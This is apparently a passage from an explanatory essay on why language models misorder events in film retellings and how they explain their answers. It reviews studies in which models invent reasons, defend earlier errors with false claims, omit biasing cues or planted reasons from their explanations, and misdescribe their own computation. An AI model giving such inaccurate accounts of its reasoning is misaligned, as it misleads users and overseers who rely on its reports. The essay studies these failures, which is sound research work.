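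These tests work for influences in the context. If the model answered from its weights, the cause could lie in thousands of training texts, and researchers would have to train another copy on different texts or examine the model's internal computation.

Asking a model to explain its answer can also interfere with the test, because the request may change how the model arrives at that answer (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The paper warns against judging an explanation from a single run, because models' outputs vary.

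### Why a plausible reason is easy to produce

When the user asks why the confession came first, the model's context contains the retelling but usually no record of the computation that produced it. The model writes its explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing with probable tokens. A remark about flashbacks fits a retelling that starts with a confession, whether or not flashbacks affected the order.

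*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how a model can report a choice it never made. Shkolnikov asked two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". For each model, the text up to that point was the same in every run, and so was the internal state, so the runs could not hold different secret choices. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked the models what they had chosen, their answers ranged across all ten options.

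In another version, the context stated which option was the secret choice, and both models recovered it in all 160 cases. Their explanations also depended on the context. When the software picked an option at random and added it to the conversation, the models gave explanations that supported that option. When the context contained both a choice and a reason, the models gave that reason.

A model can report a reason it has access to, but it can also make one up when it has none to report. Atwood's exchange with Claude is an everyday example of how easily models produce reasons, since Claude gave each new suspect a suitable motive.

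### Defending an early error

A model may also support a mistake with false claims about the subject. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always started with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. On average, ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%.

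For example, GPT-4 wrote that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and said it was John P. Hale. When asked about Hale's college in a new conversation, it correctly answered that he hadn't gone there. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims in this way, and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that once the model has written "yes", the word stays in the context, and a coherent continuation has to support it. Missing knowledge can't explain why a model makes claims that it rejects elsewhere. The percentages may be somewhat high, though, because the correct answer to the second question was always "no" in the paper's examples, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well.

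Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim of this kind about 95% of the time.

These models are old, but *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) also found that models favor their earlier answers. A model was more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. A tendency to agree with whatever is in the context therefore can't fully explain why models keep their own answers.

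A model that has put Ana's confession first might then write that Ben sold the desk because of it. The user could start a new conversation and ask whether Ben knew about the letter when he sold the desk. If the model answers correctly, it had the information it needed to avoid the false link, but the user still wouldn't know why it put the confession first.

### Influences that explanations leave out

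An explanation can also omit something that researchers know affected the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts that biased their answers. According to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the models' written reasoning didn't mention the bias.

A list of events in the wrong order is one such biasing cue. Sakhawat and colleagues found that Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite relied heavily on the order of such a list. If a model misplaced the confession because of the list, its explanation could cite flashbacks and leave out the list.

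Newer models sometimes do better. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned easy and moderately difficult cues more often than other models did, but both kinds rarely mentioned difficult ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 reasoning models by placing the same cue in either the user's message or a tool's output. How often the models' reasoning mentioned the cue depended on where it appeared and whether it stated a preference outright or only implied one. This matters for retellings because a misleading order of events can come from a user or from a page the model finds.

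A cue may also influence a model gradually, leaving no single moment for an explanation to describe. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this with reasoning that models had written after seeing a hint, without mentioning it. Progressively longer parts of that reasoning were copied into prompts without the hint. The longer the copied part, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual because the hint had slightly biased many steps. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so they may have been less inclined to reconsider.

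Hao and colleagues ran an experiment of their own that comes close to asking why a model put the confession first. They asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each of their 50 questions had an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave him out into the model's thinking text. One version was absurd (the model hates humans and Einstein was human) and the other was superficially reasonable (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked why Einstein wasn't on the list:

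| Model | Still included the item: absurd reason | Still included the item: reasonable reason | Disclosed the absurd reason | Disclosed the reasonable reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

Without the inserted text, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time, so that text caused most of the omissions. The models usually gave other reasons for them, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields. In at least one case, a model had access to the real reason, because it described the instruction in its private thinking text.

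The disclosure rates may be too low. One part of the paper states that the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, but another part implies that they asked it every time. If they asked it every time, they sometimes asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain an omission it hadn't made, and it could have disclosed the reasonable reason in as many as 63% of the real omissions. The same correction would raise Qwen3-8B's rate only to about 16%. Training against hateful language might also have made the models less likely to repeat the absurd reason.

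### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In these experiments the researchers planted the cause. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached an answer on its own.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. The model combined the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

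Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding. Something similar could happen with the order of events. The two Llama models that Pink and colleagues studied relied on an internal position signal to tell which passage came first. If someone asked such a model how it had determined the order, it might answer that an inquest has to follow a murder, because that is how a person would explain it.

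Claude's account of its working was sometimes accurate. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found inside the model the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer.

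The absence of a trace is not conclusive, because Anthropic says its method captures only part of the computation and may introduce errors. The method also took people several hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, so it was impractical for finding out why a model had misplaced a scene in a long retelling.

### Confabulation and lying

Confabulation is a false account that someone gives in place of missing knowledge. Unlike a lie, it is not meant to deceive. The term comes from the study of people with certain brain injuries, who give false reasons for their behavior. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that these patients sincerely believe their explanations.

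People without brain injuries do this too. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist.

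Psychologists have also found that people often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for another, an effect called choice blindness. In the original experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many then justified choices they hadn't made. Wu repeated this with 50 people who compared pairs of AI-written answers, and they missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the other answer appeared in its place, the participant praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

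Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim in 1.5% of cases or fewer, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models had an advantage over the people because their original choice and reasons were still in the context. When Wu removed the reasons but kept the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. This was an extreme case, as the rate rose significantly in only four of the models.

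People and models can both justify a choice they didn't make, but this doesn't show that they use the same mechanism. The human participants had to remember their choice, while a model can reread its earlier answer. It's also unclear whether a model believes its explanations the way a patient who confabulates does, so "confabulation" describes its output better than its state of mind.

Calling a false explanation a lie requires even more evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested models that made claims they could identify as false in another conversation. This doesn't show that the models recognized the claims as false while writing them, or that they intended to mislead anyone. Hao and colleagues say that models conceal the inserted reasons, and they found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during its explanations partly matched patterns associated with sycophancy and dishonesty, with highest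 correlations of 0.56 and 0.41. But they measured this in only one small model, and a correlation can't establish intent.

### When models describe themselves accurately

Some of what models report about themselves is accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025), models learned to make choices by giving random weights to different attributes, so they couldn't work out the weights from general knowledge. They could still report the weights accurately, and further training improved their reports, even for decisions unlike those they had trained on.

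Explanations can also help predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other models to predict a model's answers, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can describe how a model usually decides and still misidentify the cause of a particular error.

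Larger models may explain their own answers better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how a text would have to change for their answer to change, then checked whether the proposed change altered the answer. The share of explanations that passed rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no consistent improvement with size once models were moderately capable, but it measured something different.

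It is harder to tell whether a model can report on its own internal state instead of guessing from the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets strict conditions for such a report. The report must be accurate, change if the state changes, and not be something the model could infer from what it has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it.

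In one experiment, Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 give an irrelevant one-word answer, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Claude normally said it was an accident. Lindsey then changed the model's internal activity before the answer by adding a pattern that represents the word. Claude now tended to say it had meant to write the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect.

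Claude therefore seems to have used its earlier processing, so a model isn't always limited to the visible text when it explains itself. But Claude's explanation was false, because the researcher had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

Lindsey also tested whether models could detect such additions, and even the best models failed on most trials. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials with no added concept, it never reported one.

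Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) argue that such results may not show introspection. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the text. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying its source. On another test, simple classifiers given only the text did as well as the models.

Two other recent papers also reached different results. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal state while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the model's reports depended on the change. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added an internal state associated with pain. This state affected the model's behavior, and the model could be trained to name it without error, but without that training its reports barely differed from those in the control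 conditions. As with the probes for contradictions in short stories, a model can carry information that doesn't appear in its answers.

### Explanations of a model's own mistakes

The closest test of how models explain their mistakes concerns a different kind of error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to pick out the answer written by a seventeen-year-old. The researchers then told the models which answer it was and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 conversations.

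One model thanked the user at the start of 108 of its 114 explanations and referred to stereotypes in 68, so its confessions could sound sincere and still be formulaic. The paper concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible writing than as a record of how the models reached their judgments. But the wording alone can't show that a particular explanation is false, because a model that blamed stereotypes may really have relied on them.

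No study appears to have directly tested whether models can explain their mistakes about the order of events in a story. Using stories like those by Sakhawat and colleagues, researchers could give a model the same story twice with the list of events in a different order each time, find the cases where the order of the list changed its answer, and ask the model why it put one event first. A faithful explanation would have to mention the list.

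## What improves a retelling, and what that shows about the cause

Whatever improves a bad retelling can also help show what went wrong. If a model retells the film about the letter better after more thinking time, with no search and no attached text, missing information was not its only problem. If attaching the screenplay fixes the retelling, the model probably didn't remember the film well enough. If a model that already has the screenplay does better after writing a timeline, it had trouble organizing what it had read.

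These inferences are safest when the tester changes one thing at a time and also tries the remedies together. The invented figures below show how often a model might put Ben's promotion in the right place in 100 attempts:

| | No thinking time | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 17 | 17 |
| With the screenplay | 60 | 95 |

The promotion fits equally well in six places, so the model would score about 17% by guessing. Thinking time can't help this model when it retells from memory, but once the model has the screenplay, thinking time removes most of the remaining errors. Someone who tested thinking time only on retellings from memory would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

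### The *My Cousin Vinny* test

Caulfield asked ChatGPT for Marisa Tomei's most famous lines in the comedy *My Cousin Vinny* and the context of each. According to hpc.social's *“My Cousin Vinny” as an LLM benchmark*, which discusses his article, the answers ranged from "hilariously wrong" to plausible but flawed to accurate, depending on the version of ChatGPT. The fast, free versions tended to invent things. Explaining a line's context requires knowing where in the story it comes, so the question involves order, though only indirectly.

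The best answer came from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. One reader's comment on the article implies that a good answer took about 15 minutes, and Caulfield didn't dispute this in his reply. He got similar results with about half a dozen other films. Someone on hpc.social found it interesting that the task seemed to need so much thinking time, since the film's famous lines, plot summaries and even its script are easy to find online.

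Another reader pointed out that the best answer cited one website many times. The reader wondered whether the answer was good because of that site, and whether it would be better to go straight to a site such as Wikiquote. If the site was responsible, the test shows the value of finding a good source more than of reasoning about the film. The extra time may still have mattered, because a model that works for longer can run more searches and compare the results.

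The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the versions of ChatGPT differed in more than their thinking time and Caulfield's trials with other films were informal. The time required also depends on the software around the model. Caulfield said his own film-checking program ran on Gemini Pro 3 for about 10 cents per check.

### Thinking time with the same information

The best evidence that thinking time helps comes from tests that compare a model with and without it on the same information. In one, by Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, GPT-5 sorted presidents much better at higher reasoning effort.

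In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with video. They gave models four or six still frames from a short recording and asked which of two actions came first, or whether the frames left this unclear. In one recording, someone opens a notebook and turns on a lamp. One set of frames shows the notebook closed and the lamp off, then the notebook open and the lamp on, with nothing in between. Qwen3-VL-32B wrongly answered that the lamp came first. A version trained to reason before answering gave the correct answer, that the order was unclear.

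The benchmark has 579 such episodes. When the frames were enough to determine the order, the best open models did almost as well as three closed models from Google and OpenAI. No open model identified the cases where the frames weren't enough more than 83% of the time, while each closed model did so at least 90% of the time. Most open models gave an order even when the frames showed only one of the two actions.

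Giving models time to think narrowed this gap, even when the researchers turned thinking on in a single model without changing its weights. It mainly helped models tell whether the evidence was sufficient, rather than simply making them more cautious. In a retelling, the equivalent would be to admit that the place of Ben's promotion in the order of events is unknown. However, the prompt in this experiment included "unclear" as a possible answer, which a request for a retelling doesn't do. The episodes were also very short, with a median of 17 seconds between the first and last frames.

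Results on literary texts are less encouraging. *LitVISTA* (2026), a benchmark for the structure of literary narratives, found that thinking time greatly improved GPT-5.1 overall but made it worse at one part of the task. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the versions with thinking time did worse overall or gave unstable results. The paper suggests that a model reasoning closely about individual causes may miss how the events fit together, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

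Thinking time also has mixed effects on tracking what characters know and believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two benchmarks of this ability. It also argues that long reasoning can hurt performance on more complex questions.

The largest gains therefore came in tasks where a model could write down the items and compare them one by one. Ordering the main events of a film is partly this kind of task, if the model has a reliable record of them.

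### Giving the model the film's text

Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025), in *Movie Facts and Fibs (MF2)*, tested how much a model benefits from different records of a film. They chose 53 films from 1920 to 1970 that had few user reviews on IMDb, to reduce the chance that models already knew them. They then wrote 868 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, about events in the films that viewers would remember.

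A model judged each claim separately and got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly. Guessing would score 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score depended heavily on what it received:

| Information given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Title and release year | 43.7% |
| Synopsis from Wikipedia | 25.5% |
| Frames from the film | 37.2% |
| Subtitles | 56.7% |
| Frames and subtitles | 60.6% |

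Subtitles raised the score by 13 points over the title alone, so missing information was part of the problem. But Gemini still got 43% of the pairs wrong when given all the dialogue. Some of those errors probably come from what subtitle files leave out, such as silent actions and the names of speakers.

The synopsis, though presumably accurate, lowered the score to about the level of guessing. The paper's other figures help explain why. With the synopsis, Gemini judged 61.8% of individual claims correctly but got both claims right in 25.5% of pairs, so it must have got exactly one right in about 73% of pairs. Each pair has one true claim and one false one, so in those cases it gave both the same answer. With only the title, it did this in about 45% of pairs.

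The most likely reason is that Gemini rejected claims that the synopsis didn't mention. A short summary of the film about the letter would probably omit Ben's promotion, and a model that treated the summary as complete might deny it happened. Attaching a summary to improve a retelling could therefore make the retelling worse.

A screenplay avoids most of these problems because it names the speakers, describes the action and presents the scenes in order. It also fits in the context of current models. When only subtitles are available, Caulfield proposes that the model assign each line to a speaker, then test those assignments with searches and reasoning before describing the scene. He meant this as a fix for his own program but hadn't yet tried it.

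A program that retrieves excerpts instead of supplying the whole text can put them in the wrong order, as happened in the Book-SORT test. It can restore the order in three steps:

1. Divide the screenplay into passages and number them from beginning to end.
2. Find the passages closest in meaning to the question.
3. Sort those passages by number before putting them in the model's context.

Sorting takes almost no extra computation, but it can't recover a passage that the search missed. This matters more for a retelling than for a specific question. "When did Ben get his promotion?" resembles the scene in which he gets it, but "retell the film" resembles no particular scene, so the search could easily miss the promotion. Sorting also restores only the order in which the film tells events, so if the film opens with Ana's confession, the confession will still come first, even if it happens later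 in the story.

How a program divides the text also matters. A cut after a fixed number of words could separate "months earlier" from the sale of the desk, and the model would have no sign that the sale belongs to a flashback. *Storyline Trees* (2026) instead divides novels into scenes and groups them under plotlines and themes. A scene keeps the same time, place and characters, so its events should stay with the words that date them. But the scenes would still need numbers, because grouping them by plotline could separate Ben's promotion from the blackmail.

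### Writing a timeline first

A timeline records each event once, with its place in the film and its time in the story. The model can then retell the story from the timeline instead of working out the order as it writes.

*KnowMe-Bench* provides the closest evidence that this helps. It compares ways of storing what a model has read about a person's life, and finds that a chronological log is decisive for texts with many flashbacks. A memory that keeps only the latest known facts can record a recollection as something new. If a narrator says "I liked apples as a child," such a memory may record that she likes apples now. Similarly, when Ana confesses to hiding the letter, it could record that she hid it that day.

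The log was still necessary with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both reason at length. Stronger reasoning didn't remove the difficulty, which suggests that it lay partly in how the programs stored the events. But the benchmark's questions are about a person's life and character, and no study appears to have compared retellings written with and without a dated list of events.

Even a good timeline helps only if the model follows it. GPT-4o often wrote an accurate causal graph and then contradicted it when given that graph along with the story. It is safer to require the retelling to follow the timeline line by line, with the event's number beside each sentence, so that any departure is easy to see.

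The format of the timeline also matters. Sakhawat and colleagues asked models for a table showing how each event in a story related in time to every other event, in both directions, using 13 possible relations. For n events, this table has n(n − 1) entries, so 10 events require 90 entries and 50 events require 2,450.

The models filled in short tables much more reliably than long ones. For stories with 8 to 15 events, at least 96.8% of the entries were usable from the three models that answered most completely. For stories with more than 40 events, the usable share was 33.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 31.0% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and 9.9% for GPT-6-Luna. Usually the fault was a row with too many or too few symbols, and the scoring program could not read any of that row. When the researchers used a more forgiving program, DeepSeek's usable share across all the stories rose from 60% to 84%.

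Much of this loss therefore came from clerical errors, but the answers also became less accurate as stories grew longer. Among the entries that the original program could read, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 82% for the shortest stories to 69% for the longest, and GPT-6-Luna's fell from 80% to 59%. A numbered list needs only one line per event, so it should avoid most of the clerical errors, though a model could still misread the story while writing the list.

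### Showing the model the film

A model that can process images could learn the order of events from the film itself. In the test by Zaranis and colleagues, people who had watched a film once and answered from memory judged 84.1% of the pairs correctly. With frames and subtitles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6%, the open model InternVL3 78B 51.3% and GPT-4o 46.8%. Most or all of these people were project researchers judging films they hadn't worked on, so they may have paid closer attention than ordinary viewers.

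The gap was smallest for claims about time:

| Subject of the claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with frames and subtitles | People |
|---|---|---|
| Events and characters | 61% | 83% |
| Time, including order | 70% | 80% |
| Cause and effect | 58% | 84% |
| Emotions | 52% | 90% |

This result is encouraging for order, but only about 100 pairs concerned time, so the ten-point gap is about ten pairs. Judging a claim about two events is also easier than arranging a whole plot. The lower score for causes fits the evidence from written stories that a model can identify which of two events came first without being able to determine whether it caused the other.

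These models saw only a sample of frames from each film. Gemini received 120, or about one every 44 seconds for a film of average length, and GPT-4o received 50, or one every 106 seconds. A short event, such as Ana hiding the letter, could happen entirely between two frames. The models that Zaranis and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better, especially if they can take in more frames.

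Older results also show how much models relied on words. *Short Film Dataset (SFD)* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,078 amateur films averaging 13 minutes. With transcripts, the best models answered questions about as well as people, but with images alone they did much worse. When given only each film's title, the best language model answered 36% of the questions about these little-known films correctly, compared with 71% and 76% on two earlier benchmarks made from commercial films. A high score on a famous film may therefore reflect text about the film in the model's training data.

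In one task from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Vript-Hard*, a collection of models' answers to questions about videos, a model receives descriptions of three scenes and must put them in the order the video shows them. One video shows a display of basketball trophies, then a coach talking to young players, then a game. A version of Claude Opus put the coach first and the trophies last, and suggested that the boys had visited the display after playing. In another video, a fluffy pink mat appears before someone makes pink slime. Claude put the mat last and described it as the end result of the project.

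In both answers, Claude moved the opening scene to the end, where it would make a more typical ending, and gave a reason that the video didn't support. We can't tell from a few sample answers how often this happens, but they show that a model can substitute a more familiar order even when it has images from the video.

*NarrativeTrack* (2026) reports a related weakness. Some of its questions identify a character by their appearance in the middle of a video, and the model must describe how that character's appearance or surroundings change from beginning to end. Models did worse on these questions than on those that only went forward or backward in time, especially when they had to track changes of outfit or scene. The paper suggests that current models struggle to notice fine visual details and keep track of time at once.

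### What a full test would demand

*The Tatort Test of Intelligence* (Kramer, Baur and Reinhardt, 2026) proposes a harder test, partly as a joke. A model would watch a 90-minute episode of the German crime series *Tatort* and explain every relevant detail. It would have to identify the characters and their relationships, follow changing alliances, infer what each person believes and wants, name the culprit and justify its answer.

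Crime drama suits such a test because it contains two stories, the investigation that viewers see and the crime that they have to reconstruct. The events of the crime usually come to light out of order, and some witnesses lie about them. A model that followed the order of scenes would retell the investigation correctly but get the crime wrong.

So far, Kramer and colleagues have tried only a simpler version with the scripts of four radio episodes, each with 28 to 43 scenes. After every three scenes, people recorded the key events, the relationships between characters and the current suspects. A language model, Nemotron Ultra 253B, usually listed many more suspects than people did, which matters because listing every character as a suspect will always include the culprit.

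The researchers acknowledge that the proposal still needs exact measures and a passing score. It does not score the order of events separately, but the records made every three scenes could be used to do so. These records would also show whether a model had used information before the episode revealed it.

### Checking a retelling

Until such a test exists, anyone with access to a film can check a retelling one claim at a time, as Caulfield does with his fact-checking prompt. Checking order and cause requires some further steps:

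1. **List the events.** Put one action on each line, with the person who does it. Separate events from explanations, so that "Ben sold the desk because his promotion came with a new office" becomes a promotion, a sale and a claim that one caused the other.
2. **Attach a scene or timestamp to each event.** A subtitle file can help to find dialogue, but only the film or screenplay can confirm a silent action. For a flashback, also note when the event happens in the story. Mark any event that has no scene as unconfirmed.
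3. **Test the order of pairs.** Choose either story order or telling order and compare each event with the next one in the retelling. If every neighboring pair is right, the whole order is right, so a list of 20 events needs 19 comparisons instead of 190.
4. **Test the causal links.** Check that the cause comes before the effect in story order, and that any character who supposedly acted on a fact already knew it. Then look for a scene that shows or states the connection.

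A model can help with these steps, but its answers need checking too. It is better to ask about one pair of events in a new conversation, where the original retelling can't influence the answer, and then ask again with the events reversed. A general challenge such as "Are you sure?" is less useful. Caulfield (2025), in *The End(s) of Argument*, concluded from what he calls a very minimal test that it is a bad follow-up prompt.

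Suppose the check finds Ben's promotion at 12 minutes and the sale at 31, with no flashback between them and no mention of a new office in the film. The retelling can then keep both events in that order but should drop the word "because".
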